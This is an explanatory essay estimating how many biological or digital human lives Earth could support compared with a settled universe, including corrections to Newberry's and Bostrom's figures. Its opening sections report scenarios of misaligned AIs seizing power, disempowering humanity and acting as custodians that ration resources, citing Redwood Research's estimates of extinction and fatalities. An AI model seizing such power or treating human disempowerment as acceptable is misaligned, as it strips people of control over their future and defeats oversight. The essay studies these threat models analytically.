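# How many lives Earth alone could support if human minds ran on efficient computers

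## What is compared: a biological Earth, a digital Earth and a settled universe

Some researchers who study advanced AI think that it could one day hold more power than all human institutions together, and that humanity might survive but never regain that power. AI systems would then decide how much of the universe people could use. If people were left with a single planet, the number of lives it could support would depend heavily on whether those lives were biological or digital. Human bodies need food, land and water, while human minds running on computers would need hardware, electricity and a way to shed heat. The same planet might support many more such minds than bodies.

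The comparison has three cases. A biological Earth is home only to flesh-and-blood humans, up to the biological carrying capacity, which is the largest number the planet could support indefinitely. A digital Earth uses the same planet's energy and matter to run human minds on computers. A settled universe is a civilization spread over the reachable universe, which is the billions of galaxies that travellers from Earth could still get to, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. Humanity loses this third possibility by staying on Earth. Two ratios connect the cases. The digital multiplier is the number of digital lives that a stock of resources supports, divided by the number of biological lives it supports. Earth's share is the number of lives an Earth-bound humanity could support, divided by the number the settled universe could support.

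### Who holds power, and what humanity keeps

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) describes AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. AI might also gain power without seizing it, if firms and governments came to rely on machines for nearly everything they once needed people for. Either process can produce an AI custodian, which is an AI or group of AIs that holds final power over the world and has left humanity alive within limits it sets. A custodian might care about people a great deal, or it might spare them because doing so uses almost none of its resources.

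Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an openly speculative set of estimates from an AI safety group, puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims go badly against what their developers intended) seize power. It also puts the expected share of people killed in that case at about half. Humans might survive because keeping them alive would use so little of the resources the AIs could eventually reach that even a faint wish to do so might be enough. One reader who replied to the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

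The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats survival without power as the likely outcome and argues that the survivors would lack only matter and the computing it can do. A superintelligent AI could easily give them superb technology, but it would have to give up any matter it gave them. On this account, people could live very well within their allotment but never enlarge it. The essay doesn't set the allotment at one planet. Earth is an obvious candidate because people already live there, and Redwood Research guesses that preserving it would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources.

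### Digital minds and whole brain emulation

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, uses the term for any computer system capable of subjective experience, which would include a conscious chatbot. Counting human lives requires a narrower definition that covers only human minds, whether copied from brains or created as new individuals with minds of the human kind.

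The best-studied way to copy a human mind is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think and act as it would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a brain in fine detail, then building software from the scan that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This requires a complete record of the brain's parts and their connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. If the record and the rules are right, the behaviour of the whole brain should follow when a computer runs them.

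An emulation in this sense is more than a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up something plausible, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. This matters for a population count because a planet full of diary models might contain no surviving people.

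Nobody is close to emulating a human. Emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring down to single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring maps of a roundworm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain. The largest piece of human brain they had mapped at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Mapping also destroys the brain, because technicians must fix it chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Redwood Research counts people who consent to being transferred to a computer this way as survivors, and people who would object to it on reflection as dead.

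*How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, puts human emulation a few decades away. That estimate assumes humans do the research. An AI able to take control of the world might develop it much sooner. The starting date hardly affects the totals over thousands or millions of years.

### Why energy is the common currency

Food and electricity both supply energy, so a body, a computer, a planet and a star can all be compared by power, which is energy per second, measured in watts. The need for power is also hard to eliminate. Engineers can shrink hardware and find cheaper materials, but ordinary computing must give off some heat for every bit it erases, and the Landauer limit sets the minimum.

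A human brain uses about 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives its needs as 400 kilocalories a day, or about 19 watts (400 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds), and puts its share of the body's energy intake at 20 to 25 percent. Dividing 20 watts by those percentages gives 80 to 100 watts for the whole body, and 100 is a convenient round figure. Other measurements agree. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 415 kilocalories a day and 23 percent, while *Synapses* reports that the brain takes 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen a resting adult consumes each minute, or about 20 percent. The body's 100 watts includes only the energy in its food, not the far larger amount of sunlight that crops need to make that food, or the energy used for heating, transport and industry.

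The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, according to the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), in which the International Astronomical Union fixed standard values for such quantities. At Earth's distance, 1,361 watts fall on each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks as much light as a flat disc of its own radius, 6.378 × 10^6 metres, so the power it intercepts is:

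π × (6.378 × 10^6)² × 1,361 ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 watts

That is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth (NASA Earth Observatory, *Earth's Energy Budget*). The planet absorbs the other 71 percent, or about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, and must radiate the same amount back to space to keep a steady temperature. Waste heat from computers would also have to be radiated to space.

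Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes that digital minds would turn energy into conscious life about as efficiently as brains do, at 20 watts each. Brains show that 20 watts can be enough for a human mind, but not that computers will become that efficient. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* collects estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for a human brain. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10^18 operations a second on 21 million watts. At that efficiency, each mind would need roughly 1,200 watts to 1.2 million watts, or 60 to 60,000 times what a brain uses. The range is wide because nobody knows how to rate a brain in computer operations, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that trying to do so may be a mistake from the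 start.

### Units that are easy to confuse

The available power determines how many minds can run at once, so "minds alive at once" is the easiest number to calculate, but it covers only a single moment. "Lives per century" counts everyone who lives during a hundred years. A subjective life-year is one year as the mind experiences it, however long that takes by the clock. Quality per life-year is how good such a year is for whoever lives it, and multiplying it by the number of subjective life-years gives a rough total of well-being.

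For biological humans, the number alive at one time is close to the number of lives per century. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, a century contains about 14 billion lives. For digital minds, the two numbers could be very different. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer chips cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a human. They argue that the benefit of a longer life should depend on subjective time rather than clock time. They also expect economic pressure to cause "obsolete" minds to be deleted and immediately replaced, which could produce enormous numbers of very short lives.

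Suppose that a small computer has 2,000 watts for a century, that a mind at human speed takes 20 watts, and that power rises in proportion to speed. The owner could use it in any of these ways:

| Use of the 2,000 watts | Minds alive at once | Lives per century | Subjective life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minds at human speed, each living the whole century | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One mind at 100 times human speed, never replaced | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
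| 100 minds at human speed, each deleted after a day and replaced | 100 | about 3.65 million | 10,000 |

If we counted lives, deleting and replacing each mind daily would raise the total more than 36,000-fold, though the computer would produce no additional experience. A fast mind would look very wasteful if we counted the minds running at once, because it would count as only one.

Real estimates can be misread in the same way. Newberry calculates that a biological Earth would hold at least 100 trillion lives over a million years, at 11 billion lives per century, and that a digital Earth could support around 140 trillion minds at once. Comparing the two totals directly would suggest that going digital adds only 40 percent, because one covers a million years and the other a single moment. The fair comparison is 140 trillion with 11 billion, which gives a digital multiplier of nearly 13,000.

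Newberry's figure of 140 trillion minds comes from a footnote that assumes 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and 12 watts per mind, but the main text assumes 1,730 terawatts and 20 watts. (A terawatt is a trillion watts.) The footnote's figure for sunlight is correct. One percent of it, the share Newberry sets aside for digital minds, would run 85 trillion minds at the main text's 20 watts each, which lowers the multiplier to about 7,700.

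All these measures treat twice as many lives as twice as valuable, so people who think that value levels off as the number of lives grows will interpret the figures differently.

### What "Earth alone" can mean

The answer also depends on how much of Earth humanity gets. It might keep only the surface, with land, seas and wildlife more or less as they are and computers fitted in around them. Newberry's 1 percent of sunlight, or 1.7 × 10^15 watts, suits that arrangement. Using all the sunlight that Earth intercepts would provide a hundred times as much power, enough for about 9 × 10^15 minds at 20 watts each, but humanity would have to give up forests and farms, which need the same light.

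The most generous reading allows all of Earth's matter, about 6 × 10^24 kilograms by the IAU constants, to be rebuilt as computers. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites a rough estimate of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. At 10^17 operations a second per mind, the high end of the estimates for a brain, such a computer could run 10^25 minds, roughly a billion times as many as the sunlight Earth intercepts could power.

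At 20 watts each, however, those minds would draw 2 × 10^26 watts, about half the output of the Sun. If humanity owned every atom of Earth but only Earth's sunlight, it could not power most of the machine unless its hardware needed about a billion times less power than a brain or the planet itself supplied the fuel. How many minds a custodian's offer of "Earth" could support therefore depends largely on how much power comes with it.

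The most hopeful view is that a digital Earth would hold so many more lives than a biological one that humanity would lose much less by being confined to Earth than it seems to. Others reply that Earth would still be a tiny share of what was possible, however well people used it. Sceptics of digital life hold that digital lives on Earth should count for much less than biological ones, or for nothing. Which view is right depends on how many minds could run within Earth's limits on energy and waste heat, and on how many more could run with reversible computing, which erases no information and so can in principle give off far less heat. It also depends on how good digital lives could be and whether an AI custodian would permit them at all.

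## The view that a digital Earth would hold far more lives than a biological one

Human bodies can use very little of the energy that reaches Earth. Sunlight falls on deserts and open ocean where nobody can grow food, and crops store only a small part of the light they absorb. Computers could run on power from almost anywhere on the planet, so people who favour a digital Earth argue that it could hold thousands of times as many lives. They say that even if humanity never expanded beyond Earth, far more people could live in the future than have lived in the past. Testing the comparison requires an estimate of how many biological people Earth could support, and published estimates differ more than a thousandfold.

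### How many flesh-and-blood people Earth could support

In 1679 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek made the first known estimate of how many people Earth could support, 13.4 billion. Joel Cohen reviewed 66 published estimates in 1995, and half of them fall between 4 billion and 16 billion (Cohen 2024, *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*). Estimates from the later 20th century range from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion, and Cohen leaves one outlier of 10^16 to 10^18 people off his chart. The disagreement has grown over time. Cohen thinks this is partly political, because high figures suit people who see no problem with population growth and low figures suit people who think Earth is already too full. He also quotes a 2004 review in which Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld found a median of 7.7 billion across 94 estimates. Given current technology, they put the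 lower and upper bounds at 0.65 billion and 98 billion.

Cohen doubts that any single number means much, because the answer depends on how well people expect to live and how long Earth has to support them. In Cohen's hypothetical example, Earth can support at most 1 billion people during an ice age. A humanity confined here for a million years would then have to stay at 1 billion, or grow in warm periods and shrink in cold ones, unless people learned to control the climate.

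The newest estimate is from Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026). *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* compares the world's population in each year since 1800 with its growth rate that year. Until 1949 the growth rate rose with population, which the researchers attribute to human ingenuity, technology and fossil fuels. From 1962 it fell steadily as population rose. If that decline continued in a straight line, growth would stop at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, between 2067 and 2076. The researchers don't think Earth could sustain that many, because people would be living partly on resources that run out. They put the sustainable number at about 2.5 billion, the population at which growth was fastest between 1800 and 1949.

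Growth was still speeding up when that period ended, so 2.5 billion is roughly the world's population in the late 1940s. The figure marks the point where an old pattern broke down, not how many people the land and water could feed. P. J. Haubrock objected that demographers expect growth to slow as societies move from high birth and death rates to low ones. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*, answered that this "demographic transition" describes what happens without explaining it, and doesn't predict such a close link between growth and population size. But they agree that no sustainable figure can be free of value judgements. They also agree that new technology could break the pattern they found, which matters a great deal for an Earth run by a highly capable AI.

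Estimates that allow for better technology are much higher. Wikenigma's *Human population limits* quotes researchers at St Olaf College and the University of Oregon who modelled a planet managed entirely for people and the plants that feed them. They found that it could support more than 200 billion people with existing technology, and tens of trillions with ideal technology. They describe these figures as maximums, not desirable populations.

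Marchetti (1978), in *On 10^12*, started with a population of a trillion and asked what technology would keep them comfortable. Two-thirds would live in floating cities and the rest on land, at about 2,000 people per square kilometre. Microbes would make people's staple food from hydrogen, which would remove the need for farmland, and the cities would recycle their water. Buildings would cover about a tenth of the globe, leaving the rest wild.

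Once Marchetti had dealt with food and water this way, heat became the limit. Sunlight delivers an average of about 200 watts to each square metre of Earth's surface. If builders made enough of the surface brighter, so that it reflected an extra ten percent of that light, people could release 20 watts per square metre from nuclear or other fuels without warming the planet. With a trillion people, each has about 500 square metres:

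20 watts × 500 = 10,000 watts per person

Marchetti considered 10,000 watts a cautious figure and thought 50,000 might be possible. About 500 of the 10,000 watts would go into making food. He concluded that a trillion people could live "beautifully" on Earth indefinitely, though the report's preface describes the number as intentionally unrealistic and the analysis does not address how such a society would govern itself. The fuel supply is also less secure than his conclusion suggests. By his own figures, uranium from seawater would last about 1,000 years, after which he relies on nuclear fuels that nobody yet knows how to use.

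The physicist John Fremlin took the same reasoning to its limit in a 1964 *New Scientist* article. As Time reported it, people could reach about 3,000 billion by wiping out land wildlife, giving up meat and filling the sea with edible plankton. Giant mirrors in orbit could warm the poles and allow five times as many. Synthetic food would raise the total to a million billion, with two people on every square metre. Heat would stop growth at 60 million billion people, packed 120 to the square metre in 2,000-storey buildings. Earth's outer surface would then glow orange-red. At 100 watts a body, the people alone would give off 12,000 watts per square metre, about 60 times the sunlight that Marchetti counts at the surface. Fremlin was only half serious, but in his stages food limits the population first and heat limits it once technology improves, and heat would limit computers too.

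### Newberry's estimate, step by step

Newberry's figure of 11 billion for the biological population is a United Nations projection for 2100, which he holds constant for the rest of humanity's time on Earth. He calls it conservative because almost all published estimates of Earth's carrying capacity exceed 4 billion and some are in the trillions.

His digital figure is 1 percent of Earth's sunlight divided by the power each mind needs. Because his text and his footnote disagree about both numbers, four readings are possible:

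| Sunlight (terawatts) | Watts per mind | Calculation | Digital minds | Multiple of 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 (text) | 20 (text) | 17.3 × 10^12 ÷ 20 | 865 billion | about 79 |
| 1,730 (text) | 12 (footnote) | 17.3 × 10^12 ÷ 12 | 1.4 trillion | about 130 |
| 170,000 (footnote) | 20 (text) | 1.7 × 10^15 ÷ 20 | 85 trillion | about 7,700 |
| 170,000 (footnote) | 12 (footnote) | 1.7 × 10^15 ÷ 12 | 142 trillion | about 12,900 |

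Only the footnote's pair of numbers yields his published total of 140 trillion. The text's own numbers give a total about 160 times smaller.

The text's sunlight figure looks like a mistake, because it is about 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Newberry had probably already applied his 1 percent, so a reader who follows the text applies it twice. The change from 20 watts to 12 is harder to explain, because the footnote gives no reason for it.

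Even the 85 trillion in the table's third row is generous in two respects. Newberry writes of sunlight at the surface, but 170,000 terawatts is what arrives at the top of the atmosphere, and Clamons (2025), in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, estimates that roughly half of it never reaches the ground. Newberry also makes no allowance for losses in turning light into electricity. Clamons uses an efficiency of 20 percent for modern solar farms. With both corrections, 1 percent of the sunlight at the surface would supply:

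170,000 terawatts × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 170 terawatts

170 × 10^12 watts ÷ 20 watts = 8.5 × 10^12 minds

If each digital mind used as much power as a brain, solar panels covering 1 percent of Earth's surface and receiving average sunlight could run 8.5 trillion of them, about 770 times a biological population of 11 billion. The panels would cover about 5 million square kilometres, a little over half the area of the Sahara. Better panels or hardware that needs less power than a brain would raise the number.

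In an example run of his wider model of the human future, Newberry uses a much larger multiplier, setting digital lives at a billion times the resource efficiency of biological ones. His Earth estimate doesn't support that figure. Even all 170,000 terawatts, at 20 watts per digital mind, would support only 8.5 × 10^15 minds, or about 770,000 times 11 billion.

### Where the advantage comes from

The multiplier is in the thousands because a digital Earth would have more energy to use and each mind would need less of it. Clamons estimates that the crops, timber and pasture people manage absorb about 22 terawatts of sunlight. Newberry's 1 percent is 1,700 terawatts, or 77 times as much. If the 22 terawatts supported 11 billion people, each would need 2,000 watts of absorbed sunlight, 100 times the 20 watts of a digital mind. Multiplying 77 by 100 gives 7,700, which matches the third row of the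 table.

More energy is available to digital minds because water and nutrients, rather than light, usually limit plant growth. Clamons estimates that all the world's plants and plankton, wild and farmed, capture only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed at the surface. Farms already occupy about 45 percent of arable land, but solar panels need no soil and can stand in a desert. Each digital mind also needs less power, because it has no body to feed and doesn't rely on crops to convert sunlight into usable energy.

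Much of this advantage disappears if the biological Earth gets better technology as well. Marchetti's trillion people would use 10,000 watts each, or 10^16 watts in all. If the same power ran digital minds, it would support:

10^16 watts ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^14 minds

The digital population would be 500 trillion, only 500 times Marchetti's. If both populations have the same total power, the ratio between them is the power a biological person uses divided by the power a digital mind uses. That ratio would fall to 25 if people could live on only the 500 watts that Marchetti allows for food. Cooling systems and simulated surroundings for the digital minds would lower it further.

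Fremlin's 60 million billion people outnumber Newberry's 140 trillion minds by more than 400 to one. But Fremlin's estimate allowed the planet's surface to glow with heat, while Newberry's used only 1 percent of Earth's sunlight. With equal power, 20-watt digital minds would outnumber 100-watt biological bodies by at least five to one.

A multiplier in the thousands therefore depends on a biological population near today's. That may be a reasonable comparison, since few people would choose to live in Fremlin's tower blocks, and even Marchetti's floating cities would be a drastic change. But if we assume that advanced AI could build the computers, we should assume that it could improve farms too. A digital Earth would still hold more lives, but the multiplier is more likely to be in the hundreds than in the thousands unless hardware becomes much more efficient than brains.

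### How quickly minds could fill the planet

Newberry's figure is a capacity, which a planet might take a long time to reach. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that digital populations could grow extremely fast. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a society of whole brain emulations, which he calls "ems", whose lives would differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers.

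Hanson makes the growth argument in his essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015). Factories today can produce machines faster than societies can produce skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. An emulation is a file, so a copy of a skilled worker needs no childhood or schooling. The number of workers could therefore rise as fast as factories made hardware to run them. Hanson thinks the world economy, which has recently doubled about every 15 years, could then double every month or faster.

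If a population of one million emulations doubled every month, along with the economy, it would reach about 134 trillion in 27 months, close to the planet's capacity of 140 trillion. At one doubling every 15 years, the same growth would take about 400 years.

Hanson also expects these populations to be dense. Doubling a city's size today raises output per person by about 10 percent, but it also raises the cost of traffic congestion by 34 percent per person. Emulations could meet over communication lines without travelling, so congestion would matter much less, and most of them might live in a handful of enormous cities. Hanson thinks ordinary communities could reach about a trillion members. He extrapolates from a pattern in which the size of each era's typical community is roughly the square of the last, from bands of dozens to villages of about a thousand to cities of about a million. Three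 cases are a weak basis for such a projection, but the argument about congestion doesn't depend on it. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, he expects the cities to be nearer the poles and the sea, where cooling is easier.

Hanson points out that emulations would not depend on living ecosystems, so a collapse of farming need not threaten them. He accepts that Earth's raw materials and land would eventually run out, but thinks the number of emulations could grow enormously before then.

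Holden Karnofsky reaches similar conclusions in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*. He writes that making more computers takes raw materials, research, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could do the research and direct robots to mine, build factories and make solar panels. More computers would allow more digital people, who could make more computers. Karnofsky gives no figure for Earth, but he expects growth to continue until digital people might have to leave the solar system to find enough energy and metal. He calls the population that could result "staggeringly large".

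An Earth-bound humanity wouldn't have that way out, so its numbers would stop at whatever limit the planet or the AI custodian imposed. Hanson's argument shows that people could fill a digital Earth quickly if the custodian let them, but his reason for expecting rapid growth might not apply. His emulations multiply because they are cheap workers in a competitive economy, and a custodian with better AI workers would have no economic need for them.

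Karnofsky also notes that digital people could slow themselves down to cut costs. If power use fell in proportion to speed, this would let more of them exist at once but add no subjective life-years.

### From one moment to a million years

In Newberry's main estimate, an Earth-bound humanity lasts a million years, or 10^4 centuries. That gives 10^14 lives at about 10^10 biological lives per century, or 10^18 at 10^14 digital lives per century.

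The million-year estimate is based on natural history. Mammal species typically last 1 million to 10 million years, and Newberry cites research suggesting that the natural risk of human extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year. People may destroy themselves sooner, but Newberry replies that this could remove at most a million years from the estimate, while learning to prevent disasters could add hundreds of millions. He also calculates that biological humanity would produce 10^13 lives if it lasted about 100,000 years, and 10^16 if it lasted 100 million.

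He lists only a million-year case for digital humanity on Earth, so a fair comparison must use a million years for biological humanity too. Comparing the digital case with the longest biological future would shrink the digital lead from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Digital societies might last longer. Karnofsky points out that digital people need not age and that their surroundings need not wear out while their servers keep running. The survival record of mammals is a poor guide to how long either kind of humanity would last under an AI custodian, which could protect people from asteroids and epidemics or switch off their computers.

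The digital total also depends on how long each mind lives. Newberry calculates how many minds could run at once, then treats that as the number of lives per century, as if each mind lived for a hundred years and a new one then took its place. If each mind lived for the whole million years, there would be only 140 trillion digital lives in total. Subjective life-years avoid the problem. At human speed, the two populations would have:

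140 trillion minds × 1 million years = 1.4 × 10^20 subjective life-years

11 billion people × 1 million years = 1.1 × 10^16 subjective life-years

The ratio is still about 13,000, however often new minds replace old ones.

About 100 billion people have lived so far, according to the estimate Newberry uses. A biological humanity that never left Earth could add 1,000 times that many lives over a million years, and his digital total is 10 million times that many. If machines could run a human mind on 20 watts, Earth could support 8.5 trillion minds at once by the corrected estimate, or 85 for every person who has ever lived.

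## The view that Earth would still be a tiny share of what was possible

Computers that could run trillions of people on Earth could also run people around other stars. A digital humanity confined to Earth would support far more lives than a biological one, but it would lose the far greater number of digital lives possible elsewhere. Some people therefore think that the large population of a digital Earth is little consolation, because humanity would still be missing almost everything it could have had.

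### Why the digital multiplier cancels

Suppose Earth has power E, the reachable universe has power U, and each watt supports b biological lives. For a biological humanity, Earth's share is:

(E × b) ÷ (U × b) = E ÷ U

Going digital multiplies the number of lives per watt by M, the digital multiplier. If M is the same everywhere, Earth's share becomes:

(E × b × M) ÷ (U × b × M) = E ÷ U

Earth's share depends only on how resources are split, because M cancels out whether it is 25 or a billion. The argument over how many bodies Earth could feed therefore matters a great deal for the number of lives on Earth but doesn't affect Earth's share.

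Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, while the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10^46 watts. Ord uses "affectable universe" to mean the region that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach.

2 × 10^17 ÷ 4 × 10^46 = 5 × 10^-30

A grain of rice weighing 30 milligrams is about the same fraction of the mass of the Earth.

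Newberry estimates populations at four scales and treats digital minds as "a constant multiplier" at each, so M should cancel out of Earth's share, but in the printed figures it doesn't. His biological totals are about 10^10 for Earth and 10^35 for the reachable universe, which makes Earth's share 10^-25. His digital totals are about 10^14 and 10^44, which makes it 10^-30. Taken literally, these figures mean that going digital would make Earth's share 100,000 times smaller.

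The cause is an arithmetic slip. Newberry says that he multiplies the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10^19 people, by the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is at least 10^11:

2 × 10^19 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^30

He gives 10^25, which would be right for a galaxy of only half a million stars. His figure for the universe has the same error, because he multiplies the galaxy's figure by 4 billion galaxies to get it. The error may also explain why his example run sets digital lives at a billion times the efficiency of biological ones, since 10^34 digital minds divided by 10^25 people is 10^9.

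He also uses 4 billion galaxies for biological people but 8 billion for digital minds. With the galaxy figure corrected and 4 billion galaxies in both columns, his estimates of lives at one time become:

| Region | Biological people | Digital minds | Digital multiplier | Earth's share, biological | Earth's share, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.1 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 13,000 | 1 | 1 |
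| Solar System | 2 × 10^19 | 10^23 | 5,000 | 6 × 10^-10 | 1.4 × 10^-9 |
| Milky Way | 2 × 10^30 | 10^34 | 5,000 | 6 × 10^-21 | 1.4 × 10^-20 |
| Reachable universe | 8 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^43 | 5,000 | 1.4 × 10^-30 | 3.5 × 10^-30 |

The multiplier is now roughly 10^4 at every scale. It is a little higher on Earth because Newberry assumes 12 watts per mind there and 20 elsewhere, and because he rounds his figures. Earth's share stays near 10^-30.

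This agreement is a check on his arithmetic but not on the assumption behind it. Newberry scales both populations up in proportion to starlight, so the multiplier must be nearly constant. Ord's figure is a better test because it is based on the brightness of the galaxies rather than on any population estimate. It is within a factor of four of both shares in the table.

Counts of stars are less certain. Ord puts between 10^21 and 10^23 stars in the affectable universe, while *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21. Newberry's figures imply 4 × 10^20 stars as bright as the Sun, and Ord's figure for total power equals the output of about 10^20 such stars. These lower numbers are compatible with the higher counts because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun.

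The choice of resource makes a bigger difference. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light but has about three millionths of its mass, so it does better if we count matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that ships travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 2.27 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, including 1.88 × 10^50 kilograms of stars. Earth's 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms would be:

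5.9 × 10^24 ÷ 2.27 × 10^52 ≈ 3 × 10^-28 of all the matter

5.9 × 10^24 ÷ 1.88 × 10^50 ≈ 3 × 10^-26 of the stars

The second figure may be more useful, since Ord notes that dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up 98 percent of all matter and may be impossible to use. If humanity could turn Earth's matter into energy, Earth's share would be up to 10,000 times larger than its share of starlight, but still far too small to change the argument.

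### Bostrom's 10^35 and 10^58

According to Newberry, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that the future could hold at least 10^35 human lives if people are biological and at least 10^58 if they can be digital. The second number is 10^23 times the first, which seems to contradict a constant multiplier of about 10^4.

That ratio can't apply to Earth. Multiplying 11 billion people by 10^23 gives about 10^33 minds, and sharing Earth's sunlight among them would leave each with:

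1.7 × 10^17 watts ÷ 1.1 × 10^33 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-16 watts

A brain uses about 10^17 times as much. Newberry notes that Bostrom didn't intend the two figures as a simple scaling law.

The web page *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the passage where Bostrom derives them. For biological people, he assumes that a tenth of stars have a planet that people could live on, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes:

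0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^15 lives per star

A total of 10^35 lives therefore implies about 10^20 stars. For digital people, Bostrom surrounds every star with a Dyson sphere, a set of structures that captures most of its light, and runs computers near the Landauer limit. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on the book, gives the result as 10^85 operations, or 10^58 emulated lives. Each life then takes 10^27 operations. Spread over 100 subjective years, or 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, that is about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erases one bit at room temperature, a mind needs:

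3 × 10^17 × 3 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 10^-3 watts

Bostrom's two cases therefore differ in three ways at once, and the differences multiply:

| What differs | Biological case | Digital case | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight used | One Earth-like planet for every ten stars | All the light of every star | 2.2 × 10^10 |
| Power per person | 1.7 × 10^8 watts of sunlight (a planet's worth, divided among a billion people) | 10^-3 watts | 1.7 × 10^11 |
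| Time | A billion years | The life of the star | about 27 |

2.2 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^11 × 27 ≈ 10^23

The remaining factor of 27 implies that stars shine for about 27 billion years on average, which is reasonable because so many are small and long-lived.

Only power per person would carry over to a comparison on a single planet, and even that would mean comparing a thinly populated Earth with computers near a physical limit. Bostrom points out that settlers could raise the biological total at least a hundredfold by building more planets from spare matter or housing people closer together, and much further by living in O'Neill cylinders (huge rotating space habitats). Each of these steps would shrink the ratio of 10^23 without making digital minds less efficient.

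### Comparisons that narrow the gap

M cancels only if Earth and the rest of the universe are used in the same way. The gap narrows if Earth runs digital minds while the settlers have only bodies:

1.4 × 10^14 digital minds ÷ 8 × 10^39 biological people ≈ 2 × 10^-26

This future narrows the gap by a factor of about 10,000, but it is unlikely. Ships between groups of galaxies would have to last for millions of years, and Ord thinks such journeys would be especially hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Newberry expects digital people to make settlement easier, just as space missions are simpler without a crew. A civilization that reached other galaxies would therefore be more likely to be digital than one that stayed at home. Settlers might reject digital life on principle, but then they would probably reject it on Earth too.

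It is easier to imagine a settled universe in which most resources go to something other than human minds. If only a millionth of its resources ran human minds, while Earth's were used as before, the gap would narrow by six orders of magnitude. Newberry's hypothetical "extremely conservative reader" expects digital people to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources. If that fraction applied to the settlers' resources but not to Earth's, the gap would narrow by twelve orders of magnitude and Earth's share would rise to about 10^-18.

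Ord suggests that settlers who found the universe full of simple life might become its explorers and caretakers instead of filling it with people. Distant colonies might also change so much over billions of years that they no longer shared their founders' goals. One reader of *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* doubts that human lives are a sensible unit, because advanced societies might resemble swarms in which individuals matter little.

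But in these cases, fewer human lives elsewhere would not necessarily mean that humanity lost less by staying on Earth. If settlers would have turned galaxies into nature reserves because they valued reserves more than extra people, staying on Earth would mean losing those reserves. Colonies whose values had drifted are different, because people on Earth might not consider it a loss to miss out on what those colonies would have achieved.

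Aliens would reduce the total that was possible for humanity. Another reader of the same page raises Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens", in which other civilizations are already expanding and humanity would soon meet their borders. A third suggests dividing the total by 1,000 "or something", which would make Earth's share 1,000 times larger. Slow ships would also reduce the total. Ord calculates that travel at a tenth of the speed of light would bring only a thousandth as much matter within reach, because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed.

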